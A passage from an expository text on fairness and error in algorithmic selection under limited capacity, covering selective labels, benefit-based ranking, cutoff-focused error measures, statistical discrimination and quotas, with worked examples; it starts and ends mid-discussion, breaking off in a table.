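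Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. In the version they suggest for lending, the bank accepts everyone whose rating t is zero or more, and accepts anyone else with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This is almost 50% just below the cutoff, 12% at t = −2 and 2% at t = −4. When the bank retrains, it weights each result by the inverse of the chance of acceptance, so a borrower who had a 10% chance counts ten times and stands in for similar people who were refused. The training then looks for the rule that maximises

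profit − (λ/2) × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B)²

where λ sets how much the bank cares about demographic parity. The bank uses the new rule for a while, collects more results and repeats the process.

A simulation of parole decisions used the COMPAS records as if they were complete. Partly random rules did slightly worse than fixed cutoffs at first, but after about 100 of 200 rounds their cumulative results were better. They also produced smaller gaps in release rates, even with λ at zero. The COMPAS records probably have selective labels too, so the simulation is weak evidence about real defendants.

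Exploration can harm people while the decision-maker learns. Some borrowers take on debts they can't repay, and some parole boards would have to release people they believe are dangerous. Two applicants with the same rating can also get different decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues regard releasing defendants by coin flip as unethical, and leave open how to explore ethically in other fields. They also assume that the bank can make an unlimited number of loans, but an employer with 100 jobs who sets aside five for lower-ranked applicants has to turn away five people who would otherwise have been hired. Exploration is easier to defend in screening, where a mistake may lead only to an extra interview, though an interview reveals less than a year in the job.

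Existing records sometimes support a conclusion without any exploration. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by demographic parity. Under these measures, they test whether at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes would place the current rule among the best available. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To learn more, they have to assume that earlier selections depended only on recorded characteristics and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected. A bank with a strict cutoff fails the second condition. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their method to real cases.

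### Predicting who would benefit

When a place in a programme is meant to change an outcome, even a perfect prediction of that outcome can put the wrong people first. Suppose a caseworker can lower one tenant's risk of eviction from 80% to 75% and another's from 40% to 10%. Ranking by risk puts the first tenant ahead. With 100 tenants of each kind and enough caseworkers to help 100, ranking by risk would prevent about five evictions, compared with about 30 if tenants were ranked by how much a caseworker could lower their risk. The hospital programme similarly assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most, and a better measure of illness would not have tested that assumption.

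Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, work out what fairness requires in such cases. They define the benefit, Δ, for people with the same recorded characteristics:

Δ = P(good outcome if selected) − P(good outcome if not selected)

Their minimum requirement, benefit fairness, is that people with the same benefit have the same chance of selection in every group:

P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, G = b), for every δ

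An organisation can meet this requirement by ranking everyone by benefit and selecting from the top until the places run out. If people tie at the cutoff, it draws lots with the same odds in each group. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other rule with the same capacity and information produces more benefit on average.

Selection rates can still be very unequal. In their invented example, surgery helps cancer patients more the more severe their illness is, and the hospital can operate on half of them. Women have regular screening tests and get earlier diagnoses, so their illness is usually less severe. Ranking by benefit gives surgery to 75% of men and 25% of women. Plecko and Bareinboim would have the hospital find out why the benefits differ and decide whether the cause is unfair. If it is, the hospital can limit the gap, or rank women by the benefit they would have had if their illness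 were as severe as men's. Their assumptions imply these results:

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit first | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Gap limited to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Women's benefit adjusted | 50% | 50% | 116 |

Under the last rule, some women have surgery that raises their chance of survival by only 10 percentage points, while the hospital turns away men who would gain 23. The rule is hard to defend here, because the women already have the advantage of early diagnosis. It would make more sense if women gained less because the hospital gave them worse aftercare.

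Another idea is to require that, among patients whom surgery would save, men and women have the same chance of getting it. Nobody can check this in general, because no patient both has the operation and goes without it. Estimates of benefit from past records are sound only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the results. If surgeons chose patients who looked strong and didn't record it, surgery will appear to help more than it does. A randomized trial avoids this problem.

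Plecko and Bareinboim also examined the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients and found that women were less likely than men to get a ventilator at every level of estimated benefit. Ranking by benefit would have reduced the overall gap from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.9. But they measured benefit by oxygen levels over the following three hours, which may be a poor stand-in for survival.

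### Estimating the decision people deserved

Some records contain no outcome at all, only somebody's earlier decision. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to imitate the people who made them. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose to estimate instead the "desert decision", which is the one each person deserved. Since nobody has recorded it, they need three assumptions:

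- Once job-relevant characteristics are known, a person's group makes no difference to what they deserve.
- Unfairness runs in one direction, so nobody in the disadvantaged group got a favourable decision they didn't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group missed one they did.
- Some recorded characteristic, such as the quality of a résumé, helps to predict what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly the decision-maker treats them.

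Let τ be the share of applicants with a given résumé quality who deserve a job. Let α be the share of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group who are rejected, and β the share of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group who are hired. The hiring rates are then

disadvantaged group: τ(1 − α)

advantaged group: τ + (1 − τ)β

Separating strong résumés from weak ones gives four hiring rates, one for each kind of résumé in each group. There are also four unknowns, because τ differs between the two kinds of résumé while α and β do not. Suppose an employer hires 30% of strong and 15% of weak applicants from the disadvantaged group, and 64% of strong and 37% of weak applicants from the advantaged group. The only solution is that 60% of strong and 30% of weak applicants deserved a job, α is 50% and β is 10%.

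The third assumption is the most fragile, because a strong résumé may well protect people from prejudice. Suppose the employer rejects 40% of deserving applicants with strong résumés from the disadvantaged group, and 60% of those with weak ones. The method would then estimate that 53% of applicants with strong résumés and 18% of those with weak ones deserved a job, when the true figures are still 60% and 30%. These data would pass every check that Zhang and colleagues derive from their assumptions.

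In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the method's 95% confidence intervals for the amount of unfairness contained the true value about as often as they should when all the assumptions were true. When the second assumption failed, with one in ten decisions of the supposedly impossible kinds going the wrong way, the intervals contained the true value only about 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the assumptions to see how much the results change.

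They also applied the method to a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers 4,870 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. They estimated that 1.6% of the decisions were unfair. But the two kinds of name were split evenly across the résumés, so the first two assumptions alone make this figure half of the 3.2-point gap, and it adds nothing to the original finding. The more useful result is that the estimated discrimination was concentrated among applicants for sales jobs.

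Even if the assumptions hold, giving places to the people who deserve them is only one principle for allocating places, and the characteristics that show who is deserving may reflect earlier discrimination. Like most fairness criteria, the method also ignores limited capacity, although whether someone deserves one of two jobs depends partly on who else applied. The proposal therefore seems more useful for investigating past decisions than for providing the label to predict in a new selection.

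### Checks before training

An organisation can look for most of these problems before it commits to a label:

- List the reasons why two people who are equal on the outcome that matters might have different labels, and ask whether any of those reasons is more common in one group.
- Train quick trial predictors on several plausible labels and compare who lands above the cutoff. Then compare people from each group with similar scores on something independent of the label, such as blood tests or work samples.
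- Count how many known outcomes there are for each kind of candidate. If there are none, decide whether to explore, find another label or keep the predictor away from those cases.
- Ask whether a place is supposed to change the outcome. If it is, look for records of similar people with and without a place, and plan a trial if there are too few.
- If the label is an earlier decision, find out who made it and what they knew. Look for a later result that could replace it, even if that means waiting a year to collect one.

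## Finding the prediction errors that change who is selected

Even with a well-chosen label, a predictor makes errors, but many of them don't change who is selected. Suppose ten candidates compete for three places, and their true qualities are 91, 88, 84, 83, 70, 68, 65, 60, 52 and 40. One predictor's only error is to score the sixth candidate 10 points too high, at 78. That is still below the cutoff of 84, so the three best candidates are selected. Another predictor's only error is to score the fourth candidate 2 points too high, at 85, which puts that candidate ahead of the third and into the last place. The second predictor makes the worse selection even though its average error is 0.2 points, compared with 1 point for the first.

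Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, study how a company should choose a fixed number of products, and they prove a result that also applies to choosing people. The midpoint between the last candidate who should get a place and the first who should not is 83.5 here. If every candidate's error is smaller than their distance from this midpoint (their margin), the right people get the places. The third and fourth candidates have margins of only 0.5 points, the top two have margins of 7.5 and 4.5, and the other six have margins of between 13.5 and 43.5. If each error stayed just below the candidate's margin, the errors could average almost 16 points without changing the selection. Errors larger than the margins can also be harmless if they move scores away from the midpoint or raise everyone's score by the same amount.

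The second predictor's mistake costs the organisation very little, because it gets a candidate at 83 instead of one at 84. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give the general formula for a fixed cutoff. If a candidate's true quality is q and the cutoff is c, a wrong decision costs

|q − c|

and a right decision costs nothing, however wrong the score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) applies the same formula to decisions based on a language model's probability estimates, and draws the same conclusion, that the average error does not determine the loss.

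However, the formula measures only the organisation's loss, while the candidate at 84 loses the whole place. If close calls regularly go against one group, that group can lose many places while the organisation's results hardly change, so the organisation has little reason to notice.

### How likely an error is to matter

The chance that an error changes a decision depends on the size of the errors and the candidate's distance from the cutoff. Let d be that distance, and suppose the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that an error carries the candidate over a fixed cutoff is

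P(crossing) = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If true quality is also normally distributed and the organisation wants the best 10%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The table measures the errors in the same units, standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidate's true position | Distance below cutoff | Chance of crossing, σ = 0.5 | Chance of crossing, σ = 1 |
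|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile | 0.25 | 31% | 40% |
| 70th percentile | 0.76 | 6% | 22% |
| Median | 1.28 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25th percentile | 1.96 | under 0.01% | 2.5% |

Doubling the size of the errors makes the median candidate about twenty times as likely to cross the selection cutoff, but the candidate at the 85th percentile only 1.3 times as likely.

Errors also spread the scores out, so about 13% of the pool would clear this cutoff with the smaller errors and 18% with the larger ones, instead of 10%. An organisation with a fixed number of places therefore has to raise the cutoff, which lowers the median candidate's chance of a place to about 0.2% with the smaller errors and 3.5% with the larger ones.

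Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, offer some evidence of how many outcomes depend on the choice of predictor. Using a partly artificial version of the hospital records from the study of cost and medical need, they trained many predictors of about equal accuracy to identify patients with chronic illnesses, and used each one to choose among 1,000 patients. Any two predictors gave a patient the same decision about 95% of the time. If there are 250 places, the remaining 5% is 50 patients, 25 of whom get a place only from the first predictor and 25 only from the second, so one place in ten depends on which of the two the hospital uses.

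Jain and colleagues build on *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), which defines top-k ambiguity as the share of the pool that at least one equally good predictor would move across the cutoff. One version counts only people who now have a place and could lose it. A high share is a clear warning, but a low one is less reassuring, because equally good predictors can make the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, between 10% and 30% of the patients who qualified got no place from any predictor, depending on how the team had produced the predictors.

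### When mid-ranked candidates do matter

A small chance of crossing can still add up if enough people have it. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places and both true quality and errors are normally distributed. On average, the places go to these people (figures rounded):

| True position | Candidates | Places, σ = 0.5 | Places, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 100 | 68 | 47 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 100 | 23 | 22 |
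| Median to 80th percentile | 300 | 9 | 25 |
| Lower half | 500 | 0 | 5 |

With the smaller errors, most people who wrongly get places are just below the true cutoff. More of them come from further down with the larger errors, where each person has a lower chance of getting a place but there are many more people. The claim that mid-ranked candidates don't matter therefore holds only if the scores are reasonably accurate and there are few places.

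Some real selections have errors on the larger scale. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55 to 0.59. With that much disagreement, it makes little sense to treat only a narrow band of papers as marginal.

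The claim also fails when half the pool gets places, because the candidates near the cutoff are then the mid-ranked ones. About 20% of a normally distributed pool lies within a quarter of a standard deviation of this cutoff, compared with 9% for a cutoff at the top tenth.

Finally, errors about mid-ranked people matter whenever the organisation uses the ranking for something besides the initial selection. In the ten-candidate example, overrating the sixth candidate by 10 points moves that person up to fifth, which doesn't change the three initial offers. But if two of the three people with offers decline and the organisation goes down its list, the sixth candidate gets a place that would otherwise have gone to the fifth. The error also matters if scholarships get smaller with each rank, or if a newspaper publishes the whole list.

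The middle of a ranking is usually its least reliable part, because scores there tend to be closer together and the same amount of error is more likely to reorder them. *Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) gives the example of a university ranking in which Harvard came first every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University placed 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. Even at the top, reliability improves slowly with more data. For normally distributed qualities, Hall and Miller prove that the number of top ranks one can trust grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of observations per candidate, so doubling that number of ranks takes about sixteen times as much data.

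### Why the people who get places tend to disappoint

As the earlier formula showed, an unbiased measurement still tends to overrate the top scorer, because errors in a person's favour make them more likely to come top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions of every kind. In one of its examples, quoted in the online encyclopaedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

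The effect also occurs when many people get places. When 100 people from the pool of 1,000 get places, their scores are too high by an average of 0.39 standard deviations with the smaller errors and 1.24 with the larger ones. The other 900 people's scores are too low by an average of 0.04 and 0.14, respectively. The two groups' errors cancel, so checking the whole pool for bias doesn't reveal them.

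Calibrated predictions already account for this effect. If an employer uses uncalibrated scores and most new hires perform worse than their scores predicted, the employer learns that the scores contain error. This doesn't show that the employer chose the wrong people, because the error may have inflated everyone's score without changing the ranking.

Judging a selection by how well the chosen people do afterwards can also mislead. Lu and Smits prove that reducing the size of the errors never lowers the average quality of the people selected when the number of places is fixed, but it can when there is a fixed pass mark instead. If more than about 80% of candidates deserve to pass, and the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, somewhat larger errors raise the average quality of those who pass. The average rises because more people are wrongly rejected, many of them just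 above the mark and so below the average quality of those who pass.

### Equal predicted benefits and unequal true ones

These errors among the people who get places become important if an organisation defines fairness by how much each group benefits. Osei's study, which found that about a third of a disparity can survive a fairness rule, shows how. The decision-maker gives each person i a share zᵢ of a full grant, between 0 and 1. With ŷᵢ as the predicted benefit of a full grant to that person, the aim is to maximise total predicted benefit

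Σ ŷᵢzᵢ

with enough money for B full grants, so that Σ zᵢ ≤ B. The fairness rule requires equal predicted benefit per head in two groups of sizes n_a and n_b:

(1/n_a) Σ ŷᵢzᵢ over group a = (1/n_b) Σ ŷᵢzᵢ over group b

Suppose there is money for two grants. Group A's two members have predicted benefits of 10 and 6, and group B's have 7 and 5. The best solution gives 0.8 of a grant to group A's first member, a full grant to group B's first member, and 0.2 of a grant to group B's second member. Each group then has a total predicted benefit of 8.

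Osei's first theoretical result, Proposition 1, is that at most one person in each group gets part of a grant. Everyone else gets a full grant or nothing, if no two people in a group have the same prediction. To prove it, Osei supposes that two people in one group each get part of a grant, and moves money from the one with the lower prediction to the one with the higher. Total predicted benefit rises, so the original allocation can't have been the best. But the move also raises that group's predicted benefit, which breaks the fairness rule, so the proof has a gap.

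The result still holds when money is scarce, for a different reason. In the best solution, the fairness rule in effect multiplies all the predictions in a group by the same weight, and the limited budget sets a single threshold for both groups. People whose weighted prediction is above the threshold get a full grant, people below it get nothing, and only someone exactly at it can get a partial grant. In the example, the weights are 2/3 for group A and 4/3 for group B, and the threshold is 6.67. The weighted predictions are 6.67 and 4 in group A, and 9.33 and 6.67 in group B. This amounts to a separate cutoff for each group's unweighted predictions, with at most one person in each group exactly at the cutoff.

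Small changes in the predictions therefore move money only between these two marginal people. But a small error about someone with a full grant can still affect the gap in true benefits, because the fairness rule counts that person's predicted benefit. Suppose the prediction for group B's first member is 8.5, when the true benefit is 7. This person gets a full grant either way, but the rule now treats group B as better off than it is, and moves 0.1 of a grant from group B's second member to group A's first. Both groups then have a predicted benefit of 9, but group B's true benefit is only 7.5. Osei concludes that a small error about anyone other than the two marginal people has no effect on the gap, but this is right only for people who get nothing. For example, if the prediction for group A's second member were 7 instead of 6, the allocation would stay the same.

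The same accounting explains how each person can have a tiny effect while a third of the disparity survives. Because the predicted benefits are equal, the gap in true benefits consists entirely of prediction errors:

true gap = (1/n_b) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)zᵢ over group b − (1/n_a) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)zᵢ over group a

where yᵢ is the true benefit. In one of Osei's simulations, with 4,000 people, each unit of error about a marginal person changed the gap by only 0.0002 or 0.0003. But more than a thousand people had grants, and the errors about all of them enter the sum. If they lean in different directions in the two groups, the gap can be large even though no single error matters much.

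In the simulations they do lean. Group B made up 30% of the population and had a lower average true benefit, 1.4 compared with 2.0. The money covered 30% of the population, and the predictions were unbiased measurements. The gap against group B grew with the standard deviation of the errors, σ, approximately as

0.155 × (1 − e^(−σ/3.9))

This is nearly linear in σ while σ is below 1, and levels off at about 0.155. The gap runs in this direction because people who get places tend to be overestimated. Group B needs grants for a larger share of its members to reach the same predicted benefit, so its total contains more overestimates per member. A larger population doesn't reduce the average gap. With σ at 0.5, the average was 0.013 with 500 people and 0.015 with 8,000, though the gap varied much less between runs with the larger population.

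The census test used reported incomes in California and Texas as the true benefits and compared white with Black residents. In one run on the California data, the predictor's errors averaged only about $15 across everybody it was tested on. But among the people who got money, the gap in true income per head was $19,417 in favour of white residents without a fairness rule, and still $6,910 with equal predicted benefits. Osei retrained the predictor ten times for each state, and the remaining gap averaged $6,577 in California and $5,846 in Texas. In California it was always between 29% and 40% of the original gap.

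The exact share of errors that remains is specific to this exercise, which treats a person's income as the benefit of funding them. A real grant programme would probably care about how much a grant changes someone's life, and errors in predicting that might look quite different. The theory also assumes two groups, one budget, one fairness rule and a divisible resource. With more groups or budgets, more people can receive partial grants. If places can't be divided, the organisation usually can't make predicted benefits exactly equal, which matters a lot with two places but hardly at all with thousands. Osei also leaves out changes in the population after training, which could add errors of another kind.

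An organisation that only wants equal selection rates doesn't face this problem. But an organisation whose goal depends on how much people benefit has to know about prediction errors among the people it selects, as well as errors near the cutoff.

### Measuring error at the cutoff

*Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that focuses on errors that could change a selection. In the secretary problem, candidates arrive for interview in random order and the employer must accept or reject each one on the spot. The paper studies a version with k places, in which the employer has a prediction of each candidate's value beforehand and learns the true value at the interview. The employer starts with a shortlist of the k people with the highest predictions, and stops using the predictions if one of them is too far wrong.

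An earlier version of this method looked at the largest error about anyone, as a share of that person's true value. But the largest error can be enormous while the shortlist is perfect. If a shortlisted candidate turns out to be far better than predicted, the employer has even more reason to accept that person. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare true values with the cutoff τ, the lowest prediction on the shortlist. The cutoff error η is the smallest number for which

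τ ≤ (1 + η)vᵢ for everyone on the shortlist

τ ≥ (1 − η)vᵢ for everyone else

where vᵢ is the candidate's true value. If η is zero, nobody on the shortlist falls below the cutoff and nobody outside it rises above, so the shortlist is the best possible.

Among the ten candidates, the predictor that overrates the sixth by 10 points has a largest error of 14.7% but a cutoff error of zero. For the predictor that overrates the fourth by 2 points, both errors are 2.4%. Its cutoff error arises because its cutoff is 85 and one person on its shortlist is worth only 83. The second predictor looks better when judged by largest error, but the first is actually better, as the cutoff error shows.

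Yuan and colleagues prove that the employer's expected total is at least

1 − min(32/√k, 4η)

of the best possible total, or zero if the formula is negative. The guarantee is cautious. With η at 2.4% it promises about 90%, while the second predictor's shortlist is worth 262 out of a possible 263. The first term, 32/√k, protects the employer against very bad predictions, but only if there are more than 1,024 places.

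The cutoff error has its own limitations. If all ten scores were 10 points too high, the cutoff would be 94 and η would be 12%, even though the right three people would be on the shortlist. The cutoff error also depends only on the worst case, so it can be the same for one bad error as for fifty, and it doesn't show which group loses out. To calculate it, the organisation needs to know candidates' true values, including those of people it would normally turn away.

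### What the averages mostly describe

Average accuracy gives every candidate equal weight. In the pool of 1,000 with the smaller errors, the lower half accounts for half of the average error but almost none of the wrong selections. People below the 80th percentile account for 80% of the average error but only 9 of the 32 wrong selections. A modeller could score these people more accurately and improve the average a great deal, but this would have little effect on who gets the 100 places.

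Hu and colleagues measured a similar discrepancy in simulations of a company that chooses 6 of 60 products from customer ratings. They compared the average information in a rating, taken over all the values a product might have, with the information in ratings of products at the selection cutoff. The first measure usually predicted the average error better, but its predictions of the loss from wrong choices were off by up to almost 60%. The second predicted that loss to within about 7%, for 1 to 100 ratings per product. Products that nearly everyone rated alike dominated the average error, because such ratings give little information about exactly how good or bad a product is.

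Average bias has the same weakness, and opposite errors can also cancel out in the average. If a predictor scores the third of the ten candidates 1 point too low and the fourth 1 point too high, it selects the wrong person even though its average bias is zero. A predictor that scores everyone 10 points too high has an average bias of 10 but still selects the right people. With a fixed pass mark, though, it would let in people who should fail.

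An organisation that can do more assessment should therefore concentrate it on candidates near the cutoff. In simulations in which the company's initial beliefs were sound, a plan that did this reduced the loss from wrong choices by 15% to 81% compared with spreading the same number of ratings evenly. With real film ratings, the reduction was 6% to 25%. Collecting more ratings of the most uncertain products did about as well as spreading ratings evenly, because many uncertain products had no realistic chance of changing the selection.

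One more rating is almost worthless for a product far from the cutoff, but ten together might move it across. Hu and colleagues found that a plan that considers one rating at a time may assign no ratings to such products. A candidate with a poor first score based on little evidence could likewise be passed over for further assessment, so the organisation should consider what a full second assessment might reveal, not just one more test question.

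Modellers can also concentrate training on candidates near the cutoff. Auditors who rely on averages can miss errors there. A buyer should at least ask the vendor how large the errors are near the planned cutoff, and whether they tend to be in the same direction for each group. If the organisation's goal concerns benefits, the buyer should ask the same questions about everyone above the cutoff.

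## Comparing how much is known about each group

Organisations usually know more about some applicants than others. A university can judge transcripts more accurately when they come from schools whose graduates it has taught for years than when they come from schools it has never dealt with, and a grants committee knows more about established researchers than about new ones. The scores then contain larger errors for the less familiar group. Even if the errors average zero in both groups and both groups are equally good, one group can get most of the places.

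### One pool and two kinds of score

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of true quality, normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An organisation has good records on group A and thin ones on group B, so its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality in group A and only 0.5 in group B. Everyone above a single cutoff gets a place. The selection rates depend on which kind of score the organisation uses:

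| Places for | Calibrated predictions, A | Calibrated predictions, B | Unbiased measurements, A | Unbiased measurements, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 15.1% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 90% | 84.9% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

When 10% of candidates get places, calibrated predictions give group B an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the usual benchmark of 0.8, although the groups differ only in their records. With unbiased measurements, group A's ratio is 0.33 instead.

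These figures follow from the prediction spread, s, which is the standard deviation of a group's scores. If S is a calibrated prediction of quality Q, then Q = S + e, where e is the part of quality that the records don't reveal and is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of S and Q is therefore the variance of S, and the correlation is

ρ = s² / (s × 1) = s

So the spreads are 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. For an unbiased measurement, M = Q + e, and the error e is uncorrelated with Q instead. The covariance of M and Q is then the variance of Q, which is 1, and the correlation is

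ρ = 1 / (s × 1) = 1/s

This makes the spreads 1.25 and 2. With either kind of score, the share of a group above a cutoff c is 1 − Φ(c/s). To select the top 10% by calibrated predictions, the organisation needs a cutoff that satisfies

½[1 − Φ(c/0.8)] + ½[1 − Φ(c/0.5)] = 0.10

The cutoff is 0.83, which is 1.03 spreads above the mean for group A and 1.65 for group B. With unbiased measurements, the cutoff is 2.07, which is 1.65 spreads above the mean for group A and 1.03 for group B. The percentages selected from the two groups swap exactly because the larger spread is 1.6 times the smaller in both cases.

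A calibrated prediction departs from the average only as far as the evidence justifies. There is little evidence about group B, so most of its members score close to the average of 0, and few score above a high cutoff or below a low one. Unbiased measurements include their full error, which spreads group B's scores widely and puts more of its members at both extremes. At a capacity of 50%, the cutoff is the mean, so half of each group is above it regardless of the spread. The imbalance between the groups grows as places get scarcer. If 1% of the pool is selected, using calibrated predictions gives about 98 of every 100 places to group A.

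Neither kind of score treats equally good people alike. These are the chances of a place when 10% of the pool is selected:

| True quality | Calibrated, A | Calibrated, B | Unbiased, A | Unbiased, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 4% | 3% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 1 | 35% | 9% | 8% | 27% |
| 2 | 83% | 23% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 99% | 43% | 89% | 71% |

With calibrated predictions, an excellent candidate from group B has a lower chance of selection than an equally good candidate from group A, because group B's records contain less information. With unbiased measurements, candidates with a true quality of 2 have nearly the same chance in either group, but many average members of group B are selected because measurement errors happen to raise their scores.

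### Statistical discrimination

Economists call this kind of inequality statistical discrimination. It requires only that evidence be less reliable for some people than for others, and can occur without dislike of a group or false beliefs about it. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Edmund Phelps, who used it in 1972 to explain racial differences in wages. In his model, an employer sees a noisy signal of each worker's productivity and pays what it expects the worker to produce. In the example, a measurement of 2 implies an expected quality of 1.28 for someone in group A but only 0.5 for someone in group B. Workers from the less-known group therefore earn less than others with the same signal when that signal is high, but more when it is low, because a measurement of −2 implies −0.5 for group B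 and −1.28 for group A.

Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed the argument in 1977. The employer they describe treats people of equal expected ability equally, but people of equal true ability then get systematically different results, as Lazar Reich (2021) explains in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*.

Emelianov and colleagues put both kinds of score into one model, which also allows for bias and for real differences between groups. A candidate's true quality W is normal with mean μ and standard deviation η, and the decision-maker sees

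Ŵ = W − β + σε

where β is the amount by which assessors underrate the candidate's group, σ is the size of the errors in that group, and ε is a standard normal error. All of these except ε can differ between groups.

They compare two decision-makers. The group-oblivious one ranks candidates by Ŵ, either because it doesn't know how large the errors are or because it may not use group membership. The Bayesian-optimal one knows all the parameters and ranks candidates by their expected quality:

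E[W | Ŵ] = λ(Ŵ + β) + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = η² / (η² + σ²)

This shrinks each score toward its group's mean μ, by an amount that depends on the group's reliability λ. If the groups are equally good and nobody underrates either of them, the group-oblivious decision-maker uses unbiased measurements and the Bayesian-optimal one uses calibrated predictions.

Let α be capacity, as a share of the pool, and let Δ stand for group B's figure minus group A's. If group B's estimates have the larger spread, s, the group-oblivious decision-maker selects group B at the higher rate exactly when

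α < Φ((Δμ − Δβ) / Δs)

If group B's expected qualities have the smaller spread, t, the Bayesian-optimal decision-maker selects group B at the lower rate exactly when

α < Φ(Δμ / Δt)

In the example, the groups have equal means and the assessors are unbiased, so both formulas give Φ(0), or 50%. If assessors mark group B down by 0.3, the first limit drops to Φ(−0.3/0.75), or 34%, so the noisier scores help group B only if fewer than 34% of the pool get places. The second limit stays at 50% because the Bayesian-optimal decision-maker corrects for the bias.

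Emelianov and colleagues think it should be fairly easy to tell which decision-maker an organisation resembles, because only one of them takes account of the group. That holds if the organisation selects on a plain exam mark, but is less clear if it uses a predictor trained on outcomes. Such a predictor may learn to shrink the scores of people with little data on record, even if it isn't given their group.

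### What quotas do to quality

Many people assume that a quota must lower the quality of those selected. In this model the effect depends on the scores. Emelianov and colleagues study what they call the γ-rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least γ times the other's. Setting γ to 0.8 gives the familiar benchmark, and setting it to 1 gives demographic parity. With places for 10% of the pool, the example works out as follows:

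| Scores and rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, one cutoff | 15.1% | 4.9% | 1.19 |
| Calibrated, γ = 0.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 1.16 |
| Either, demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Unbiased, γ = 0.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 1.12 |
| Unbiased, one cutoff | 4.9% | 15.1% | 0.99 |

Moving places from group B to group A raises average quality until the selection matches the one in the first row, and lowers it after that. Demographic parity lies between the two unrestricted selections, so it lowers average quality by about 4% for someone who uses calibrated predictions but raises it by 15% for someone who uses unbiased measurements.

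Emelianov and colleagues prove that when there is no bias and no real difference between the groups, demographic parity improves a group-oblivious selection at every capacity except 50%, where it changes nothing. If assessors mark group B down by 0.3, this improvement is no longer guaranteed at capacities between 34% and 50%. In that range, both decision-makers select group B at the lower rate, and demographic parity makes the selection worse at some capacities.

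They also limit the possible loss for a Bayesian-optimal decision-maker. If the groups are equally good, there is no bias, mean quality is not negative and no more than half the pool gets places, then

quality without a quota / quality with demographic parity ≤ 1 + p(ν − 1) / (p + (1 − p)ν)

where p is the less-known group's share of the pool and ν is the ratio of the two spreads of the raw estimates. The limit in the example is 1.23, and the actual ratio is 1.04. If the less-known group is a minority, the ratio can never reach 2.

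The proofs assume normal distributions, so the team also simulated 10,000 candidates whose true quality followed three other distributions. Demographic parity raised the quality of group-oblivious selections by up to 60% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. They then treated the marks of 384,977 candidates in an Indian university entrance exam as true quality and added random errors, which were up to ten times as large for women as for men. With the largest errors, demographic parity improved small selections by about 20%. When the errors were equally large for both sexes, it lowered the quality of small selections by about 2%, because more men had very high marks. These tests suggest that the mathematical results also apply to realistic distributions. They can't show whether women's marks contain more error than men's, because the researchers invented the errors.

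The quota in the last two rows of the table takes places away from group B, the group about which less is known. If that group is a disadvantaged minority, many people will find this perverse. Calibrating the scores instead would improve quality even more, but group B would lose about two thirds of its places. Demographic parity achieves about three quarters of that improvement and takes only a third of group B's places, so it is a reasonable compromise where the law permits a rule that refers to groups.

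### When equal opportunity favours the less-known group

An organisation may care less about average quality than about finding particular people, such as patients who have a disease or children who would do well in a special programme. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study this case, in which a score is a calibrated probability that someone is qualified. They describe unequal knowledge by tail dominance. Group A has tail dominance over group B from a probability t upwards if

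P(S > r | G = a) ≥ P(S > r | G = b), for every r ≥ t

That is, wherever one puts the cutoff above t, at least as large a share of group A clears it.

Suppose the two groups have 500 members each, there are 100 places, and the qualified people are those whose true quality is in the top 10%. Each group has 50 of them. If the organisation scores everyone by the probability of being one of these people, group A has tail dominance from a probability of about 16%. The places then go as follows (figures rounded):

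| Aim | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people selected from A | Qualified people selected from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most qualified people | 65 | 35 | 32 | 13 | 45 |
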